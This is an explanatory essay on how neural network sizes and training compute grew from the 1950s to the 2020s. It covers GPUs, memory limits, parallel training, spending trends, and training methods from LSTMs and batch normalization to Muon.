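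The answer also depends on whether one follows average models or record models. Moore's law is best compared with the largest network of each period, which in 2014 would have been the large version of Word2Vec, with around 10 billion parameters. Word2Vec represents the meaning of each word as a list of numbers, and these lists, one for every word in a huge vocabulary, make up most of its parameters. A trend that doubles every 39.1 months and ends at 30 million parameters in 2018 gives about 13 million in 2014, so Word2Vec was nearly 800 times as large as the trend would suggest.

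Villalobos and colleagues treat Word2Vec as an outlier because it works so differently from most other models, which is reasonable for a study of typical model sizes. With Word2Vec included, the largest models grew from 10 parameters in 1952 to 10 billion in 2014. That is 29.9 doublings, or one every 25 months, which almost exactly matches Moore's law. Without Word2Vec, they would have fallen behind. Because a trend in records can depend on a single model, there is good reason to prefer a line fitted to many models, even though it measures something slightly different.

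### Comparing two networks

The simplest way to estimate growth is to take one early and one late network and calculate

doubling time = months between them / log₂ (later size / earlier size)

For the longest comparison within the back-propagation era, natural endpoints are NETtalk, with 18,629 parameters in 1987, and the speech recognizer described in *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), with 100 million. That is 5,368-fold growth, or 12.4 doublings in 28 years, one every 27 months. Moore's law at two years per doubling would give 14 doublings and a network of 305 million parameters, about three times the size of Deep Speech 2. The shortfall is small for such a long period, but it would be large against the popular 18-month version, which gives 18.7 doublings and 7.8 billion parameters.

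From LeNet-5 to AlexNet, by contrast, parameter counts grew faster than even the 18-month version of Moore's law. They rose from 60,000 to 60 million in 14 years, which is about 10 doublings, or one every 17 months. Doubling every two years would have produced a network of only 7.7 million parameters by 2012.

Putting the four networks in order shows where the difference comes from.

| Interval | Growth in parameters | Doublings | Doubling time |
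|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk (1987) to LeNet-5 (1998) | 3.2-fold | 1.7 | 78 months |
| LeNet-5 (1998) to AlexNet (2012) | 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 17 months |
| AlexNet (2012) to Deep Speech 2 (2015) | 1.7-fold | 0.7 | 49 months |
| NETtalk (1987) to Deep Speech 2 (2015) | 5,368-fold | 12.4 | 27 months |

Nearly all of the growth falls between LeNet-5 and AlexNet, but this pair exaggerates how much a typical model grew. LeNet-5, with its shared weights, was small for 1998, and Morgan's group had trained speech networks several times as large years before. AlexNet was large for 2012. The line fitted by Villalobos and colleagues passes through about 430,000 parameters in 1998 and 8 million in 2012. LeNet-5 had a seventh of the first figure and AlexNet seven times the second, so the slow growth before and after this pair does not show that networks in general stagnated in those years. Comparing NETtalk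 with Deep Speech 2 also exaggerates typical growth, though less, because NETtalk had about half as many parameters as the line would predict and Deep Speech 2 about six times as many.

The doubling time of 27 months is measured from NETtalk to Deep Speech 2, but other choices of networks are just as defensible. Starting instead from Pomerleau's 1988 road-following network, which had about 105,000 connections, gives 33 months. Starting from the 1989 zip-code reader, which had 2,578 parameters, gives about 20. The end point can also vary, because Amodei and colleagues trained a series of networks with 38 million parameters each to compare different numbers of layers at a fixed size. Measuring from NETtalk to one of those gives 31 months.

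NETtalk also did nearly the opposite task to Deep Speech 2, turning spelling into sounds rather than sounds into spelling. Comparing Deep Speech 2 with a hybrid speech recognizer from 1992 gives a doubling time of 33 months, assuming the older network had 300,000 parameters. For image recognition, comparing AlexNet with the larger zip-code reader of 1989, which had 9,760 parameters, gives 22 months. Some of the difference between the two original pairs therefore reflects a real difference between the fields, or at least between the networks that became famous in them.

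A pair of this kind shows that people trained networks of those sizes in those years, and over a long interval it gives a usable average growth rate. If the size of one endpoint were unrepresentative by a factor of ten, the estimated doubling time would change from 27 months to 21 or 37. That error is large enough to put networks ahead of Moore's law or behind it, but too small for the true doubling time to be six months or ten years. A pair can't show whether growth between its endpoints was steady, and it can't show how typical models grew unless both networks were equally typical of their time.

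### No jump around 2012

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, a yearly competition in recognizing objects in photographs. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the top-5 error fell from 26.1 percent to 15.3 percent. This error is the share of photographs for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. Histories of the field often date the rise of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, from this result.

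Epoch AI found no such jump in 2011–2012 in any field it studied. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón inferred from this that deep learning's success did not come from an algorithmic improvement. They suggest that neural networks had been getting larger and better for years and overtook rival methods around 2012. They call the evidence for this weak and say that the amount of data makes it hard to be certain.

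AlexNet's size is consistent with the finding. A network that began with LeNet-5's 60,000 parameters and doubled in size every 18 to 24 months would have had between 8 and 39 million by 2012. AlexNet was 1.5 to 8 times as large as that, which is unremarkable because even networks from the same year could differ by more. In 1989, ALVINN had 14 times as many parameters as a zip-code reader.

However, the data could hide a real jump for the same reason. They include roughly 48 models from before 2010, or about 12 per category over sixty years, so a threefold or fivefold jump would be lost in the scatter. Statistical language models such as Hiero also raise the sizes recorded before 2012, while the later entries are mostly neural networks, so a sudden increase in the size of neural networks alone could look smooth in the combined series. A better test would use only neural networks within one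 field, but few are available from the years just before 2012.

Even if the curve was smooth, better algorithms could have contributed to the growth, because many separate inventions can together produce a smooth curve, as Moore's 1975 analysis of chips showed. Network size may have grown in the same way, with new training methods making each larger size worth building. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that a new method for reducing overfitting in AlexNet's fully connected layers was very effective. Without it, training a network of 60 million parameters might have been possible in 2012 but not worthwhile.

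Parameter counts also measure a model's size, not its performance. In speech recognition, error rates stopped improving in about 2000, then dropped suddenly, in some cases by half, when researchers introduced deep networks. Steady growth in size could have caused that drop by making networks more accurate than older methods. A better way of training networks of the same size could also have caused it, and a graph of parameter counts would look the same in either case.

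Goodfellow and colleagues offer better evidence for continuity than the graph does. They argue that learning algorithms from the 1980s work quite well, but that this was not apparent as late as 2006, perhaps simply because the hardware of the time did not allow enough experiments. They add that changes to the models had made very deep networks easier to train. Their position is more moderate than Epoch AI's, since they give most of the credit to computing power and data but accept that new methods also helped.

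Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón considered training compute and data set size arguably more important than parameter counts. Training compute doubled roughly every two years from 1950 to 2010 and about every six months after that, according to Our World in Data. Developers in the early 2010s were therefore using far more compute to train models, even though the trend in model size had barely changed.

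## How did hardware make larger networks possible?

Until the early 2000s, a researcher who wanted to train a larger network could wait for a faster processor. LeNet-5, from 1998, had six times as many parameters as the larger zip-code reader of 1989 and eight times as many training images, yet it took about as long to train as the earlier network had. Its processor had a clock speed of 200 megahertz, or 200 million steps per second. Clock speeds rose for a few more years, then leveled off in the mid-2000s.

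Heat limited clock speeds, because the power a chip uses grows with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. Engineers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip as long as each generation of smaller transistors also ran at a lower voltage, but eventually the voltage could hardly fall any further. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, observed that clock speeds were hitting this power limit and that most new processing power came from putting several cores, or complete processors, on one chip. Their test machine ran at 3.16 gigahertz, 16 times the clock speed of LeNet-5's processor. Processors sold today run at most about twice as fast as their machine.

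Transistor counts kept growing, but the added transistors now helped only programs that could divide their work among many cores.

### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

Training a neural network divides very well. For a batch of examples, the calculation in one layer is

Y = f(WX + b)

where W has one row of weights for each unit and X has one column of inputs for each example. Each entry of the product WX is one unit's weighted sum for one example. No entry depends on any other, so thousands of small processors can work on them at once. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 units, working on 192 examples, needs about 2.1 million such sums with 4,096 multiplications each. The backward pass consists mainly of two more matrix multiplications of the same size. One passes the error back to the layer before, and the other gives the slope for each weight. This is why training takes about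 three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone.

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip designed to calculate many points of an image at once. The GTX 280, a video-game graphics card that Raina and colleagues used, had 240 simple cores. Compared with an ordinary processor (CPU), it devoted more of its transistors to arithmetic and fewer to caches and control logic, which a CPU needs for programs that branch unpredictably. Matrix multiplication follows the same steps every time, so it loses little by having less cache and control logic.

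Moving data onto the card was slow, however. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and only 0.5 percent of that time was spent on the calculation. The rest was spent copying numbers between the computer's main memory and the card. They therefore kept all the parameters on the card throughout training and transferred the examples in large groups.

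GPUs were also hard to program. Until 2007, anyone who wanted to train a network on one had to express the calculation as a series of drawing operations. That year Nvidia, the maker of the GTX 280, released CUDA, a language similar to C that gave programmers direct access to the GPU's cores.

### What one graphics card could do

Raina and colleagues worked with deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabeled data. Published examples had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and they wanted to train one with 100 million. They measured how long it took to train single layers of four sizes on a million examples each.

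| Parameters | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13-fold |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16-fold |
| 36.9 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68-fold |
| 45.1 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73-fold |

They attribute the larger speed-ups to the GPU's more efficient handling of large matrices, but their timings suggest that the CPU's slowdown mattered more. Between 4.2 and 36.9 million parameters, the GPU's time per parameter fell by 15 percent, while the CPU's rose 3.6-fold. On networks that connected each group of units to only a small patch of an image, the GPU was just 10 times as fast as the CPU, because the work consisted of many small multiplications. They built a four-layer network of this kind with 96 million parameters.

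A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used the same model of card to train fully connected networks with ordinary back-propagation (*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, 2010). Their five networks had between 1.3 million and 12.1 million weights and were trained on distorted versions of the 60,000 digits used for LeNet-5. The largest misclassified 35 of 10,000 test digits, the best published result at the time, and the smallest misclassified 49. Training the largest took 114.5 hours on the GPU, which ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the CPU. On the CPU, it would have taken about six months.

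That factor of 40 may overstate the GPU's advantage. Cireşan and colleagues mention that special CPU instructions could have made the CPU up to four times as fast, but they don't seem to have used them in the comparison. Raina and colleagues compared their GPU with well-optimized software running on both CPU cores, so their figures are more reliable. Still, the card could update up to 5 billion weights a second, 47 times as many as the 40-chip Ring Array Processor of the early 1990s.

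Switching to GPUs gave researchers a speed-up of 40 to 73 times, which would take 11 to 12 years at the pace of Moore's law, but they could make the switch only once. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

### The memory limit

Keeping the parameters on the card made training fast, but the network had to fit in the card's memory. A parameter stored at the usual precision of the time takes 4 bytes, so 250 million parameters fill one gigabyte (GB). Training also requires storing a slope for each parameter, which takes another 4 bytes, and many training methods keep a running average of past slopes, which takes 4 more. Adam, a method now widely used, keeps two running averages, bringing the total to 16 bytes per parameter.

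The outputs of the units, called activations, take up memory as well. The backward pass needs them, so the computer has to store them for every example in the batch, a point that Grosse, in *CSC321 Lecture 12*, gives as the reason why the number of units matters. Altogether,

memory ≈ bytes per parameter × parameters + bytes per activation × units × examples in the batch

AlexNet's 60 million parameters take up 240 megabytes at 4 bytes each. Training also stores a gradient and a running average for each parameter, which brings the total to 720 megabytes. Storing one number for each of 650,000 units and 128 examples takes another 333 megabytes, and the error signals of the backward pass can take as much again. The total is then about 1.4 gigabytes, not counting the images, extra copies of some layers' outputs and temporary working space.

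Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network on two GTX 580 cards with 3 GB of memory each. They report that the network's size was limited mainly by this memory and by how long they were willing to wait for training. They put half of the units in each layer on each card, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers, which limited the time spent on communication. The third layer took input from both cards, while the units in the fourth and fifth layers took input only from their own card.

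Training took five to six days on the two cards. The two-card network trained slightly faster than a one-card network with half as many feature maps in most of its image-processing layers, and its top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower. Krizhevsky and colleagues don't report how long training would have taken on a CPU.

### Dividing a network among many machines

Data parallelism spreads the training examples over several chips. Pomerleau's group used it on Warp in 1988. Data parallelism does not help when a copy of the network is too large for one chip, so AlexNet's designers used model parallelism, in which each chip holds only part of the network.

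Google tried to avoid the limit by using ordinary CPUs, which have access to much more memory. In 2012 *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, by Dean, Corrado and colleagues, described DistBelief, a system that combined both kinds of parallelism. It divided a network among several machines, and only units with connections to another machine had to send their outputs there. It could also run many copies of the divided network on different examples. Another set of machines each stored a share of the current parameters. The copies fetched parameters and sent back their slopes without waiting for one another, so a copy often worked with slightly outdated parameters. Dean and colleagues had little theory to show that this was safe, but it worked well in practice.

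How much the extra machines helped depended on the network. An image network with 1.7 billion parameters ran more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one. Its units were connected only to small patches of the previous layer, so relatively few outputs had to cross between machines. A fully connected speech network with 42 million parameters ran fastest on 8 machines, at only 2.2 times its speed on one. It slowed down with more machines because each one needed the outputs of every unit in the previous layer. Even the image network's speed-up was only about 15 percent of the ideal 81-fold.

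In the best-known experiment of this kind, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, 2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million images, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total for three days. A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013) trained a similar network, with 1.8 billion parameters, in a couple of days on three commodity off-the-shelf (COTS) machines with four GPUs each. Twelve GPUs could replace 16,000 cores partly because GPUs were faster at this work, but probably also because coordinating 1,000 machines slowed them down considerably.

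Coates and colleagues first had to reduce the time spent sending data between machines. A GPU could calculate the gradients for 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but sending the resulting gigabyte of data to another machine took at least 8 seconds over ordinary Ethernet. They bought a network that could carry 56 billion bits a second, which cuts the time to about 0.14 seconds, and assigned each GPU the units for one region of the image.

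They also changed the neural network to suit the GPUs. Their first program reached only 300 billion operations a second on GPUs capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the units into blocks that shared the same patch of input, so that each block became an ordinary matrix multiplication. After this change, the main calculations ran at 700 to 890 billion operations a second.

| Work | Parameters | Hardware | Reported speed |
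|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues (2009) | 45 million | one GTX 280 | 73 times a dual-core CPU |
| Cireşan and colleagues (2010) | 12.1 million | one GTX 280 | 40 times a CPU; 114.5 hours |
| AlexNet (2012) | 60 million | two GTX 580s | five to six days |
| DistBelief (2012) | 1.7 billion | 81 CPU machines | over 12 times one machine |
| Coates and colleagues (2013) | 11.2 billion | 16 machines, 64 GPUs | about three days |

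By 2013, a university laboratory could train a network with 11.2 billion parameters, more than 6.5 times as large as DistBelief's, but it performed worse than the laboratory's own network with 1.8 billion parameters. The larger network's best single unit for recognizing faces was right 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.2 percent in the smaller one. For cats, the figures were 69.4 and 73.0 percent. Guessing would have given 64.7 percent in both tests. Coates and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found algorithms that made good use of a network that large.

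Splitting large networks across chips has since become unavoidable, because parameter counts have grown much faster than the memory on each chip. The largest GPU memory grew from 4 GB in 2009, according to Raina and colleagues, to 288 GB in Nvidia's B300, introduced in 2025. It doubled about every 31 months, slower than Moore's law. Over nearly the same period, large networks grew from the 96 million parameters in Raina and colleagues' network to at least a trillion, doubling about every 15 months.

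At 16 bytes per parameter, training the network of 2009 would need 1.5 GB of memory, plus room for activations. Training a trillion parameters needs 16,000 GB, or 56 B300 chips, not counting activations. For mixture-of-experts models, this memory requirement depends on the total number of parameters, even though each token uses only a small share of them.

Developers now usually combine the two methods, as DistBelief did. Each group of chips holds one copy of the network, and many groups work on different examples. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips, and the number needed depends mostly on the amount of arithmetic. Memory mainly determines how developers have to divide the work.

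### How fast training compute grew

Sevilla and colleagues compiled the training compute of 123 milestone models and found a clear break in its growth around 2010. Compute doubled every 21.3 months before that year and every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. The earlier figure is based on only 19 models and could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 31 months. The later one is based on 98 models, with a range of 5.0 to 6.2 months.

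The switch to GPUs came at about the right time to explain the break, but the gain was too small to explain the whole break. Doubling every 5.6 months gives about 26 doublings in the twelve years after 2010, compared with 7 at the old rate. A one-time 40- to 73-fold gain accounts for about 6 of the 19 extra doublings. Developers must have achieved most of the rest by using more chips, running them longer and buying chips that improved faster than the old trend.

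OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reports even faster growth. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The original version gave Moore's law an 18-month doubling time, which would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the same period, according to a passage quoted by AI Impacts, a research group. OpenAI later changed this to a two-year doubling time, which would have produced only a 7-fold increase.

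| Source | Period | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2009 | 19 milestone models | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | 98 milestone models | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | late 2015–2022 | 16 large-scale models | 9.9 months |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | about 15 selected models | 3.4 months |

The two studies differ mainly in which models they include. The 2018 study covered only about 15. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, these were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute. The last was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned by playing against itself and used an exceptional amount of compute. Sevilla and colleagues included many more ordinary models. They treated AlphaGo and other very large projects since late 2015 as a separate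 group, whose compute started far above the general trend and then grew more slowly.

The 3.4-month doubling time depended heavily on that end point. GPT-3 appeared about 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. At the rate found in 2018, the compute used in the largest training run would have grown about 550-fold in that time, but Sevilla and colleagues cite a calculation that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

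Their division into groups is also open to question. They first picked the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that matched, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. The rate of 5.6 months does not depend on this division, because it is the same with or without the largest models.

In their summary of the study, Sevilla and colleagues also say that training compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. Their fitted trend gives a factor of about 55 million over twelve years, so the larger figure probably compares an ordinary model from 2010 with one of the largest from 2022.

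Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 update with three times as much data, estimated that training compute grew 4- to 5-fold a year. It also found signs that growth among the largest models slowed around 2018, which fits the long gap after AlphaGo Zero.

### Better chips, more chips and more money

Besides multiplying chips, speed and training time, one can calculate a model's training compute from the money spent on it:

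training compute = money spent on computing × operations per dollar

Longer training runs count as spending here because they occupy the chips for longer. This formula separates the growth in training compute into a part due to cheaper computing and a part due to larger budgets.

OpenAI found that training computation grew 300,000-fold after 2012, which is 25,000 times the 12-fold increase expected from Moore's law. Larger budgets and longer runs probably do not explain the whole difference, because chipmakers were also adding circuits for less precise arithmetic, which is faster and good enough for training. OpenAI counted every operation equally regardless of precision, so the number of operations a dollar could buy may have grown more than 12-fold.

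More direct figures exist for recent years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, at 5-fold a year since 2020. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. Dividing the two gives

5 / 1.49 ≈ 3.4

so spending and run length together would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of 4- to 6-fold for the growth in compute, which puts the result between 2.7 and 4.0. Its separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year agrees well with this.

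However, the two growth rates cover different periods, and chips improved unevenly. Epoch AI found that price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If chips improved more slowly between 2020 and 2023 than afterward, larger budgets explain more of the growth than the calculation suggests.

Since 2020, training compute among the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold. If price-performance had improved 1.49-fold a year throughout, cheaper computing would account for a factor of about 10, and higher spending and longer runs for a factor of about 1,000. At that rate, price-performance doubles every 21 months, a little faster than the two-year version of Moore's law. Training compute has doubled much faster, every 5.2 months, because companies paid for more computing.

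The companies' accounts show the same increase. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling every year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These sums include the cost of running models for customers, so they don't show how much went into training.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If training runs keep growing 5-fold a year while the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that stock will have to double each year, unless the run also takes longer. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the supply of fast memory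 held back chip production in 2025, while transistors had little to do with the shortage.

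## Which training methods made larger networks trainable?

Faster hardware let researchers build networks they did not yet know how to train well. Coates and colleagues' network of 11.2 billion parameters did worse than their smaller one. Since the 1980s, researchers had also found that networks with many layers often learned less well than those with one or two. Much of the trouble came from back-propagation.

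### Vanishing and exploding gradients

To find the slopes for an early layer, back-propagation passes the error back through every later layer. The simplest case is a chain of L layers with one unit each, where layer k multiplies its input by a weight wₖ and applies the activation function f. The slope that reaches the bottom of the chain is

slope at the bottom = slope at the top × (w₁f′₁) × (w₂f′₂) × … × (w_L f′_L)

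where f′ₖ is the steepness of f at layer k's current input. Networks of the 1980s commonly used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve whose steepness never exceeds 0.25. With weights of 1, ten layers shrink the slope to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth, so gradient descent hardly changes the first layer. Larger weights can cause the opposite problem. If each factor is 1.5, the slope grows 58-fold over ten layers and more than 600 million-fold over fifty, and a single step can throw the parameters far from any useful setting.

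Sepp Hochreiter analyzed this problem in his 1991 thesis at the Technical University of Munich. He studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and feed their state back in at the next step. They use the same weights at every step, so the factors don't average out. One second of speech, cut into 10-millisecond slices, takes 100 steps. Over those steps, a factor of 0.9 per step leaves 0.003 percent of the gradient, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi proved that, in the recurrent networks they studied, the conditions that let a network store information reliably despite noise also make its gradients vanish.

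In 1997, Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory (LSTM) to address this problem. An LSTM updates its memory cells by addition, so a gradient passing back along a cell is multiplied by a factor close to 1 at each step. It learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart, and it became the standard network for text and speech and remained so until the late 2010s.

### Pretraining and better initial weights

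In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh found a way around the problem for networks with many layers. They trained one layer at a time, so no slope had to pass through more than one layer. The first layer was trained to model the patterns in images, and each later layer was trained on the outputs of the one before it. A final stage adjusted the whole network. Their network had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights, and it misread 1.25 percent of test digits. The best fully connected network in their comparison that used only back-propagation misread about 1.5 percent.

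Layer-by-layer pretraining revived interest in deep networks, but it soon proved unnecessary. Cireşan and colleagues set their digit-recognition record in 2010 with a network that had five hidden layers and used no pretraining.

In the same year, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio traced part of the problem to the random weights with which training begins. When a signal passes through a layer with n inputs, its variance changes by a factor of about n × Var(w), where Var(w) is the variance of the weights. A common rule drew weights evenly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which makes that factor 1/3. Five layers then cut the variance 243-fold and the typical size of the signal 16-fold. Slopes on the way back shrink in the same way. Glorot and Bengio proposed

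Var(w) = 2 / (inputs + outputs)

which keeps both factors near 1. On artificial images of simple shapes, the new rule cut the test error of a network with five hidden layers from 27 to 16 percent, at no cost in computation.

### Rectified units, dropout and better steps

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its steepness is 1 when the sum is positive, so the activation function no longer shrinks the slope there. Krizhevsky and colleagues, who built AlexNet, found that a small image network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times as fast as one with an S-shaped function. ReLUs also block about half of the signal, so in 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft doubled the variance of the initial weights to compensate. This let them train a 30-layer network that had failed to learn under Glorot and Bengio's rule.

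Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off a random half of a layer's units for each training example, so that no unit can depend on particular others being present. AlexNet used it in two of its fully connected layers, which roughly doubled the number of training steps. In 2014 Nitish Srivastava and colleagues used dropout to train a network with more than 65 million parameters on 60,000 handwritten digits. The network had over 1,000 parameters per example, far more than the rules of thumb of the 1990s allowed, yet it misclassified only 0.95 percent of the test digits.

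Other methods changed the size and direction of each step. Momentum, which Boris Polyak introduced in 1964 and neural network researchers took up in the 1980s, keeps a running total of past steps:

new step = μ × last step − η × slope

With momentum μ = 0.9, a constant slope eventually produces steps ten times as large as it would without momentum, while slopes that keep changing sign mostly cancel out. Ilya Sutskever and colleagues showed in 2013 that momentum, with carefully chosen initial weights and a slowly rising μ, could train deep networks about as well as a much more elaborate method that also used curvature.

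Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, gives every parameter its own step size. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, write the rule for AdamW, its most common variant, as

new w = w − η × m / (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here m is a running average of the slope, and v is a running average of its square. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the last term, weight decay, pulls each weight toward zero. If all the slopes in a layer become 1,000 times smaller, m and √v shrink equally and the step stays about the same, so Adam can keep a layer learning even when its slopes are small.

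### Normalization and residual connections

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google presented batch normalization in 2015. It controls the signal throughout training, whereas good initial weights do so only at the start. For each unit, it subtracts the average over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. The network then learns two further parameters that set a new average and spread.

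Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalization on Inception, an image classifier that had needed 31 million training steps to reach its best accuracy. The method alone cut this to 13.3 million. The more stable signal also let them raise the learning rate fivefold and drop some other precautions, changes that would otherwise have been too risky. These changes cut the number of steps to 2.1 million and accounted for most of the 14-fold reduction. Deep Speech 2 applied the method to recurrent layers as well.

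Depth still had a limit. Later in 2015 He and colleagues compared image networks of 18 and 34 layers, both with batch normalization. The deeper one had a higher error, even on its own training images, so overfitting could not explain the difference. Nor did He and colleagues think that vanishing gradients were to blame, since batch normalization had kept the slopes at a healthy size. They changed each block of layers so that it computes

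output = input + F(input)

where F is what the block's layers calculate. A block that has nothing useful to add can simply learn F = 0. The added input, known as a residual connection, also contributes 1 to the block's slope, so slopes have a direct path to the early layers.

With residual connections, the 34-layer network's error fell from 28.5 to 25.0 percent, below that of the 18-layer network. Kaiming He and colleagues then trained a network with 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, but with about the same number of parameters, 60 million. Developers first used residual connections to make networks deeper and later to add parameters. A version with 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty but did worse on new images than one with 110 layers, probably because the data set was too small for it.

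### The transformer

An LSTM reads a text in order and cannot process word 100 before word 99, so it makes poor use of a graphics processor's ability to do thousands of calculations at once. In the transformer, introduced in 2017, each token can use information from every other token within a single layer. The network calculates a query and a key for each token, multiplies queries by keys to score how relevant each token is to the others, and combines the tokens' information according to those scores. During training, it processes all positions in a text together as large matrix multiplications. Gradients can also pass between two distant words in one step.

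The transformer combined this mechanism, called attention, with residual connections, dropout, Adam and a relative of batch normalization. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimates that the transformer matched a 2014 LSTM translation system with 61 times less training compute.

### Muon and the trillion-parameter run

AdamW remained the usual way to train large language models for years. Its main alternative is Muon, which Keller Jordan published in 2024. AdamW treats each weight separately, whereas Muon works on a layer's whole weight matrix. Muon averages past slopes into a matrix, as momentum does. This matrix usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones, so an ordinary momentum step changes the layer almost entirely along the strong ones. Muon makes all the directions about equally strong before taking the step.

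It does so without calculating the directions, by repeating a cheap series of matrix multiplications. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, give the effect on a direction of strength x as

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Muon scales M so that no strength exceeds 1, then applies this formula five times. Directions with strengths of 1 and 0.1 both end up with a strength of about 0.7.

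Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank at first when Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tried it on larger models. Some weights kept growing until the number format could no longer represent them precisely. Adding AdamW's weight decay solved this, and adjusting the step size to each matrix's shape made training more stable. Muon then needed about 52 percent of AdamW's training compute to reach the same result. It also stores one running average per parameter instead of AdamW's two, which reduces memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 12.

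The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports a further problem in a trial run with 53 billion parameters, where the largest attention scores soon exceeded 1,000. Scores that high can cause sudden jumps in the error, known as loss spikes, and sometimes ruin a run. After every step, the team's remedy, MuonClip, checks the highest score S in each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side). If S exceeds 100, MuonClip multiplies both the weights that produce the queries and those that produce the keys by √(100/S). For a score of 400, it halves both sets of weights, which brings the score back to 100.

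Moonshot used MuonClip to train Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The attention scores stayed at MuonClip's limit of 100 for about the first 30 percent of the run and then fell on their own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, two other large Chinese models, as trained with Muon.

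It is less certain how much compute Muon saves. Wen and colleagues compared it and nine other methods with a carefully tuned AdamW. They found that many earlier comparisons had used poor settings for AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one popular recipe made AdamW twice as fast. Compared with the tuned AdamW, Muon and similar methods trained models with 0.1 billion parameters 1.4 times as fast, but models with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast.

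Muon would be of little use to large developers if that decline continued, but *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that it matched or beat AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, and that only Muon kept improving as batches grew. Large batches let developers divide the work among more chips, so this may matter more to them than a small reduction in arithmetic. Each Muon step takes more arithmetic than an AdamW step, and *Gram Newton-Schulz* finds that the extra amount grows quickly with model size. It is still small compared with the rest of the arithmetic when batches contain millions of tokens.

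### How much compute better methods saved

Hernandez and Brown measured progress by retraining image classifiers from different years and counting the operations each needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1 percent. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer passes over the data and half as many operations per pass. The compute required had halved every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law, which OpenAI takes as a doubling of computation per dollar every two years, gives an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

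The 44-fold figure depends on how Hernandez and Brown measured it. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly for the later networks than for AlexNet, and this often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. But they could not count the progress made by AlexNet itself, because no earlier network had reached its accuracy. They think such new capabilities account for more progress than later reductions in computation do.

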